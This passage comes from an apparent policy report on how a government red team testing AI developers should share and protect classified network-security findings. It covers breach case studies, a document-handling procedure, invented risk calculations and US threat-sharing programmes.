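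The years before publication may have been useful to the thief too. Schneier pointed out in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017) that stolen tools are much more valuable while the theft is secret. EFF argued in *NSA's Failure to Report Shadow Broker Vulnerabilities Underscores Need for Oversight* (2016) that the NSA should have reconsidered its silence about the flaws once it knew others might have the tools. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency eventually warned Microsoft, but not the public.

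A testing agreement should therefore require the agency to tell the developer promptly if it loses, or suspects it has lost, the finding or the gateway tool. The agency may need to keep the circumstances of the theft secret, but it can still tell the developer to close the connection immediately.

Government systems also store companies' reports of their own weaknesses. In January 2024, over parts of two days, an intruder had access to a device connected to CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants had used to submit site security plans and assessments of their own vulnerabilities. CISA (2024) told the plants in a letter that submissions from June 2007 to July 2023 might have been exposed. Its investigators found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data or got past the first device. The data was encrypted, and the intruder couldn't access the keys.

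The encryption probably limited the harm, but much of the data no longer needed to be stored. The chemical programme had expired six months before the intrusion, and some of the submissions were more than 16 years old. Vumetric's *Chemical facilities warned of possible data theft in CISA CSAT breach* (2024) cites sources who said a second CISA system, the Infrastructure Protection Gateway, may also have been affected.

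Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into American telephone companies, also broke into one state's Army National Guard network and remained there from March to December 2024. According to a Homeland Security memo quoted in Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a ‘serious escalation,’ experts warn* (2025), the stolen data included administrators' login details, network diagrams, and traffic between that network and its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories. One state's weak security therefore exposed information about all the others.

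A network diagram can show attackers much of the route through a network, even though it isn't a proven weakness. Officials feared that the stolen diagrams would help Salt Typhoon attack other National Guard units, and the group had already reused similar material. According to ITPro's *‘All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised’*, it stole 1,462 network configuration files from about 70 government and infrastructure organisations between January 2023 and March 2024. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks* says the group later used at least one stolen file to exploit a flaw in another government agency's network.

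### A handling procedure for the company

The classified report stays in an approved room under government rules. The developer has to protect everything else, including the tearline, the repair plan, the tickets and the results of log searches. Labeling these materials under the Traffic Light Protocol doesn't prevent theft. The following procedure would suit the example.

1. Name one owner for the finding, and a deputy. The owner decides who may read what, and is responsible for the finding until its destruction.
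2. Give each reader access when their work starts and remove it when the work ends. People who have done their part don't need to keep the document.
3. Store the papers on a system apart from the network under test, with its own logins and two-step authentication.
4. Split the finding so that no working document contains the whole route.
5. Number every copy and record who has it. Block printing and downloading unless the owner approves them.
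6. Word repair tickets neutrally, and leave the evidence out of them.
7. Exclude the papers from company-wide search, AI assistants and training data.
8. Log every access, and keep the log where neither the readers nor an intruder can change it.
9. Have someone other than the owner check the log and the list of readers each week.
10. Destroy the papers after the last retest.

The third step is the most important, because the red team has just shown that an intruder can get into the office network. If the company stores the finding there, a real intruder could learn which weaknesses remain. Microsoft took this step after its loss by separating its bug database from the corporate network and requiring two authentications. A few dedicated laptops and a small storage service outside the company's normal login system would be enough for one test.

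Splitting the finding takes some thought. In the example, the owner could divide the tearline like this.

| Document | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Account list | Engineers who manage logins | Thirty unused accounts to disable today, including copy-07 |
| Storage change | Storage engineers | Make the storage check each login itself, and test the result |
| Log search | Analysts | Look for unexplained logins by the thirty accounts |
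| Index | Owner and deputy | How the three jobs fit together and which is most urgent |

A thief who got only the account list would have to work out which of thirty accounts mattered, and would have little time to do so. All thirty should be accounts that the company ought to remove anyway, or engineers will waste effort removing some only to hide which ones matter. Splitting the findings also means that a storage engineer who sees only one document may miss a problem that is obvious from the whole. The owner should therefore compare each proposed repair with the full tearline, and show an engineer more whenever the repair's design depends on it.

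A ticket headed "Disable unused accounts, batch 3" is accurate and reveals little. The heading "Copy-07 can read the weights and nobody will notice" would show anyone who could search the ticket system what to exploit. Because the neutral heading doesn't convey urgency, the owner has to set the ticket's priority and deadline, and should call the engineer responsible.

Many companies connect AI assistants to documents, email and chat, so an intruder with one employee's login could ask the assistant for a list of open security problems. An assistant that enforces each employee's permissions is safer, but it may still have summarised a restricted document in a meeting note that everyone can read. The owner can test for this by putting a harmless, distinctive phrase in the finding, asking the assistant about the finding from an ordinary employee's account, and checking that the phrase does not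 appear in the answer.

Access logs help even after a theft. Mozilla could tell which entries its attacker had opened and when, so it knew which flaws to worry about. Without such a log, the developer would have to assume the thief had read everything. The weekly check should look for anyone who opens all the documents in one sitting, or reads them at odd hours or without a current task. The company's internal security staff, some of whom may be former intelligence officers, can investigate anything unexplained. They should apply the same checks to every reader, including the owner, and not single people out by nationality.

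Backups keep copies of a finding even after the owner deletes it. If the separate system encrypts each finding with its own key, the owner can make those copies unreadable by deleting every copy of the key. The owner should also shred the numbered paper copies. If the company's lawyers expect a lawsuit, the owner should hold off on destroying anything, since destroying evidence could be illegal.

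The company should keep the design rule that came out of the finding, along with the date and result of the retest. If the red team plans to return months later, the owner can keep the test instructions until then and destroy the evidence and the route sooner.

### Secrecy or speed

Sharing the findings with fewer people lowers the chance of theft but may delay the repair, leaving the weakness open to other intruders for longer. These invented numbers show how the two risks compare. Suppose an intruder has a 0.2% chance each day of finding and using copy-07 without help. Each person who has the whole tearline adds 0.005 percentage points to that daily chance, through a stolen laptop, a careless message or a betrayal. Each person who has only one of the split documents adds 0.001 percentage points.

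| Arrangement | Days to repair | Risk per day | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forty read everything | 10 | 0.40% | 4.0% |
| Only eight read anything | 30 | 0.24% | 7.2% |
| Eight read everything and 32 read their own part | 12 | 0.27% | 3.3% |

On these assumptions, telling only eight people is the most dangerous choice, because the account stays open for an extra 20 days. The risk from each reader would have to be five times higher before telling eight and telling all forty were equally dangerous. Splitting the finding is slightly safer than either, even though it adds two days.

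Sharing a finding widely is no longer safer when more readers would barely speed up the work. Removing the connection behind the gateway might take 60 days with eight readers and 55 with forty, because most of that time goes into installing equipment and moving people to it. At the same daily rates, the risk would be 14.4% with eight readers and 22% with forty. The developer should therefore share the account finding widely but limit the connection work to a few readers.

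AI is making it more important to act quickly. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that attackers are using AI to work faster and on a larger scale, sometimes with agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into poorly protected devices. If AI doubled an intruder's daily chance of finding copy-07 independently, the total risk would rise to 6% with forty readers and to 13.2% with eight. AI could also help a thief exploit a stolen finding sooner, which would give the developer less time to react to a leak.

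### One store for every developer's weaknesses

The agency that tests several developers will accumulate findings more valuable than any one company's. The public doesn't know how the government would store them, and the existing arrangements for secret information about AI models aren't reassuring. Tucker reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) that many details of the model-testing process were confidential.

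Several agencies already have reason to ask for such material. VandeHei reported that the laboratories told both the NSA and CAISI about their progress on breaking encryption. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others before deciding which models are covered frontier models. Breaking Defense also lists the Commerce, Homeland Security and Treasury departments among those the NSA must consult. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads the new AI task force. Each of these offices could claim an interest in a developer's network weaknesses, though none of this gives them a right to see those weaknesses. Sharing the findings with more offices would create more copies that could be stolen.

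A central store does have advantages. Its analysts could notice that five developers use the same faulty gateway, and could check whether the advice sent to all five, taken together, reveals too much. The NSA may also guard its systems better than a young company does. But the companies would still keep their own copies, so a central store adds to the risk of theft.

Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of having its findings stolen in a year, and the agency, which stores copies of all five sets, has a 1% chance of having them all stolen. If the thefts are independent, adding the agency's store raises the chance that at least one developer's findings are stolen only from 9.6% to 10.5%, but it raises the chance that a thief gets all five sets from almost nothing to 1%. A foreign service with all five sets could choose the least protected developer, or attack all five before any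 of them had made repairs.

The agency can keep most of the advantages without putting everything in one searchable collection. It could encrypt each developer's findings with a separate key and limit access to the team that ran the test. To spot problems that developers share, a few analysts could keep an index of the products involved, such as a gateway's make and version, without the routes or account names. Staff who collect foreign intelligence should have no access.

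Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters compound, so before the test the developer should ask how many of them will be able to open its file. It should ask again after the last retest, when the answer ought to be close to zero. Federal records rules may prevent the agency from destroying its report, but they don't require keeping it on a system that analysts can search, so the agency could move it to an offline archive and delete the working copies as soon as the rules allow.

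## Choosing a channel for a given finding

The red team in the example can send an unclassified tearline now, wait until the developer has cleared staff and brief them in full, or do both. Waiting leaves the weights exposed, but every extra reader makes the gateway tool more likely to leak. American agencies have shared secret threat information with companies for almost twenty years. Most of that information described foreign hackers' methods rather than test results, but the record gives some idea of how useful the secret part is.

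### The programme for defence contractors

The Defense Department began sharing cyber threat information with its contractors in 2007 and made the programme permanent in 2013, according to ODNI, DHS, DoD and DOJ's *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016). The department's Cyber Crime Center also analyses malware for members and helps them respond to break-ins.

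The current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015). To join, a company must be a contractor with a computer system that handles protected defence information, so an AI developer with no defence work can't join. To receive classified information electronically, over a network called DIBNET-S, the company also needs a Secret facility clearance, approved storage, and an account for handling government encryption equipment.

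The programme normally limits even its unclassified information to American citizens in the company who need it. An ordinary tearline doesn't have this limit. Under the programme, a foreign engineer who built the weight storage would need a government exception before she could read any of the information.

In May 2011 the department began testing a way for contractors to benefit from secret data without seeing it. The NSA gave internet providers "signatures", patterns that identify known malicious software. The providers used them to filter the contractors' incoming email and redirect traffic bound for malicious sites. About halfway through the planned 90 days, deputy defence secretary William Lynn said the pilot had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions at about 20 companies, according to the Pentagon's *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses*.

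Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon, which gave the study to Congress but didn't publish it. ExecutiveGov, summarising a *Washington Post* report, says that only 2 of the 52 cases of malicious activity were detected using NSA data that the companies didn't already have. Benton's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* adds that the early signatures were "stale when deployed". The researchers still concluded that internet providers could be trusted with the NSA's data, and that companies with weaker defences had the most to gain.

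Lynn's hundreds of attempts and the study's 52 cases may both be right, because one case can involve many attempts. The study's figure is more useful here because it separates what the secret data added from what the companies could have done alone. The secret data added two detections in the 52 cases, or about 4%, though with so few cases the true share could be several times higher. Those two cases might also have been the most dangerous. The head of US Cyber Command acknowledged the early shortcomings but said the department had since applied the lessons, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better*.

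The department opened the programme to every company with a facility clearance in May 2012. Kyzer, the editor of ClearanceJobs, reported that companies would pay an internet provider to do the scanning. The NSA now also offers contractors a service that blocks connections from their computers to known malicious addresses. NSA's *Cybersecurity Services* (2024) reports 4 billion blocks, of which more than 140 million, or about 3.5%, came from indicators the NSA provided. Other sources might also have supplied some of those indicators.

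According to another article from the Council on Foreign Relations, the creators of DIBNET-S expected its classified data to be the main attraction, but members benefited more from collaborating with each other. More recently, the network seems to have carried little classified material. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General found that the Defense Department shared no classified threat indicators or defensive measures with the private sector in 2023 or 2024, though the network may still have carried other classified reports.

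The pilot's results are a poor guide to the value of a red-team finding. Many companies may see the same malicious email, so a commercial security firm can often supply the same signature, but the developer is unlikely to learn from another source that copy-07 can read its weights. The lesson for the agency is to check how much of a secret is already public before building an expensive channel to protect it.

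### Secret signatures for other industries

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over the signature scheme and opened it to other critical industries as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) describes a slow start. Forty organisations were taking part by May 2014, but from only 3 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Two providers were operating. The department had added none since it took charge in February 2013, and vetting a new one could take eight months.

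The providers received 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One complained that some were duplicates and most were unclassified and available elsewhere. Homeland Security's analysts reviewed every indicator by hand but had no way to check whether it was unique to the programme.

CISA closed the service in December 2023. According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, CISA had decided that any likely successes from classified indicators didn't justify the technology and staff costs, and it shared none in 2024. In June 2026, the rules for defence contractors still listed the service as one that members could join.

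A similar service wouldn't have protected the weights in the example. The gateway stands between two of the developer's own networks, so an attack on it would never pass through the internet provider's filters. The developer could install a secret filter inside its network instead, but the agency would then have to describe its tool to somebody.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

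Congress passed the main law on exchanging cyber threat information in December 2015. It protects companies that share such information from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests. It also required four parts of the government to write procedures for sharing information with companies, including classified information with cleared people there.

The law's definition of a threat indicator includes methods of exploiting a vulnerability, so it arguably covers the red team's attack route. The fix might count as a "defensive measure". But the procedures that ODNI, DHS, DoD and DOJ issued in 2016 did not change the existing secrecy rules. The procedures encourage agencies to write tearlines but provide no new funding.

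A developer could benefit from the FBI's ability to give known or potential victims temporary clearances to see specific information about an ongoing threat. The intercepted message might qualify, because it suggests that foreign spies are looking for accounts like copy-07. The gateway's flaw would be less likely to qualify unless someone other than the red team was using it.

The FBI seldom clears private-sector staff. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General counted 12 private-sector clearances from the FBI in 2023 and 19 in 2024, and seven of the 19 people were still undergoing background investigations. Homeland Security authorised 256 in 2023 and 396 in 2024. By comparison, its automatic system for exchanging unclassified indicators received more than 10 million indicators in 2024.

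The same review lists classification among the obstacles to sharing. The Treasury said that threat information from other agencies was usually classified, which made it much less useful, and that declassified versions often arrived without context. Officials at the Commerce and Justice departments had no way to move indicators from classified systems to the unclassified ones they needed to protect. Yet the inspectors general found that the departments sharing classified indicators had classified them properly, so better classification decisions alone wouldn't solve the problem.

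Uncertainty about liability also makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to experts GAO consulted for its November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The 2015 Act predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats hard to report under it.

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until 11 December. It lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 and for three days in early 2026, and Congress has since passed only short extensions. Industry groups want the annual defence bill to extend it through 2035, as the House version would. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, says any long renewal must include a provision barring federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing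 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

If the Act lapsed again, the NSA could still brief the developer, but the Act would no longer protect the company when it shared new information, such as a warning to a rival that uses the same gateway. Michael Daniel, who now leads an industry group for sharing threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change without a long-term renewal.

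### Knake's classified network

Robert Knake, the former White House cybersecurity official, has argued for giving other critical industries a network like DIBNET-S. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Preparing for the Future* (2019), he said classified briefings are good for raising awareness but no use for day-to-day defence. Secret signatures can block an attack, but they don't show who is behind it, why they chose the company or what they may do next. A network would let companies get that context quickly and discuss it with the government and one another.

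A paper for the Council on Foreign Relations proposed starting with a few banks, which would use secure phones and laptops to handle Secret information over the ordinary internet. It also proposed changing the clearance rules so that a company's chief executive and directors need not be cleared or American. Homeland Security would first clear the cyber intelligence staff of the most critical companies and test whether it could reuse some of the companies' own background checks.

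Knake takes several objections seriously:

- **Leaks.** About five million Americans already had clearances, and more readers would mean more risk. He would send each company only what it needed for defence.
- **Foreign owners and reluctant executives.** Many infrastructure companies have foreign investors, and some American chief executives refuse background checks. His changes to the rules are meant to solve this.
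- **Delay and cost.** Hundreds of new applicants would lengthen the queue for clearances. He would let Homeland Security charge companies and keep the money.
- **Spying for business.** The United States has long opposed government espionage that helps companies compete. Knake would limit collection to threats against infrastructure, but officials would still have to decide which companies to help and what other intelligence work to drop.

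One official expressed the general doubt to Knake by asking, "is the juice worth the squeeze?" CISA's later decision to stop using classified indicators strengthens that doubt. It doesn't refute Knake, because signatures lack the context he thinks companies need most. But there is no good public evidence that context sent over DIBNET-S has prevented thefts, either. Homeland Security cancelled an earlier government network for infrastructure companies in 2013 because no information was flowing over it.

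A Secret network couldn't carry the Top Secret report on the red-team finding, but it could carry follow-up questions if the agency wrote its answers at the Secret level, which would save the engineers some trips. If five developers used the same gateway, their cleared staff could also compare repairs, the kind of collaboration that DIBNET-S members valued.

### Comparing a thin report with a full briefing

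The choice of channel for the gateway flaw depends on how quickly an enemy might find it. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the eight months, which is roughly the average wait for a Top Secret clearance.

Suppose an enemy has a 3% chance each month of finding the flaw and stealing the weights. The chance of theft within *n* months is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 3% for one month and about 22% for eight. A full briefing in month eight always leads to a repair, but the weights are exposed until then.

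The agency could instead send a tearline after one month that recommends a repair without revealing that the gateway failed. This has a 60% chance of closing the path at once and a 40% chance of leaving it open, perhaps because the engineers choose a cheaper repair. If a full briefing follows in month eight, the chance of theft is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 21.6%, or about 10%. Without a briefing, a path left open would stay open until the next annual test in month twelve, and the chance of theft would rise to 14%.

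Sharing the finding could also expose the method. Suppose losing the gateway tool would be half as bad as losing the weights, and the chance of losing it is 2% through the tearline and 4% through the briefing. If a 1% chance of losing the weights counts as one point of expected harm, the tearline adds one point and the briefing adds two.

| Choice | Risk of theft | Cost of exposing the method | Total points |
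|---|---|---|---|
| Full briefing only | 21.6 | 2 | 23.6 |
| Tearline only | 14.0 | 1 | 15.0 |
| Tearline, then full briefing | 10.5 | 3 | 13.5 |

Doing both is best on these numbers, but it beats the tearline alone by only 1.5 points. Changing a single assumption can change which option is best.

| Changed assumption | Briefing only | Tearline only | Both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tearline fails only 10% of the time | 23.6 | 6.8 | 7.9 | Tearline only |
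| The tearline always fails | 23.6 | 31.6 | 24.6 | Briefing only |
| The enemy's monthly chance is 0.5% | 5.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | Tearline only |
| The enemy's monthly chance is 10% | 59.0 | 35.7 | 31.8 | Both |
| Exposing the method costs twice as much | 25.6 | 16.0 | 16.5 | Tearline only |
| Staff are already cleared, so the briefing is in month one | 5.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | Briefing only |

With the other original numbers unchanged, using both the tearline and the briefing is best when the tearline's chance of failure is between about 22% and 95%. Below that range, the briefing adds too little to justify the risk to the tool, and above it, the tearline adds too little.

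Getting staff cleared before the test helps most, cutting the briefing's total from 23.6 points to 5. The cleared staff would still need approved repair instructions for their uncleared colleagues, so the real total would probably be closer to 6.

A retest can also make the briefing unnecessary. If the red team checks the repair and briefs the developer only when the path is still open, the total for doing both falls from 13.5 points to 12.3. Retesting after two months and immediately sending a clearer tearline if the first repair has failed would be better still. If the second tearline is as likely to work as the first, and a briefing follows only if both fail, the total is 8.4. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the agency may have to leave the same information out of both tearlines.

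Sending the tearline first carries one danger that the comparison leaves out. A manager may think the tearline has solved the problem and cancel the clearance applications. The applications should continue until the repair has passed a retest.

### Matching the channel to the fact

The agency can use a different channel for each finding in the report. It can send the facts about copy-07 to the entire security team the same day, tell only the executive about the intercepted message in a one-time read-in, and reserve the full briefing for the gateway's flaw.

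The costs below are the developer's, and leave out the repair itself.

| Channel | Speed | Detail | Cost | Readers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tearline | Same day if written with the report, perhaps weeks if requested later | The account, the repair and a test of it | Very little | All forty, including foreigners | The finding looks routine |
| FBI warning about a real intrusion | Sometimes nine months late | Ideally the machine, the times and something to search for | Staff time to search the logs | Anyone the company chooses | Too vague to act on |
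| One-time read-in | Possibly a day | Whatever the agency allows | Travel | A few people | Later questions need new permission |
| Briefing for staff with full clearances | About eight months, or a year if the company needs clearing too | The whole report | About $600,000 a year for security staff, plus travel | Eight | They can't give colleagues the reason for the repair |
| The same briefing in the developer's own SCIF | 12 to 24 months or longer | The whole report, available every day | About $600,000 more over three years | The same eight | The room is ready too late |
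| Classified network such as DIBNET-S | At least six months for a company with no clearance | Up to Secret | Security staff and approved storage | Cleared staff at defence contractors | It can't carry a Top Secret report |
| Secret signatures through an internet provider | Up to eight months to vet a provider, when the service existed | None for the developer | The provider's fee | The provider's cleared staff | It can't see attacks inside the company's network |
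| Report to the gateway's manufacturer | As long as the patch takes | The flaw itself | Installing the patch | Eventually everyone | The agency loses its tool |
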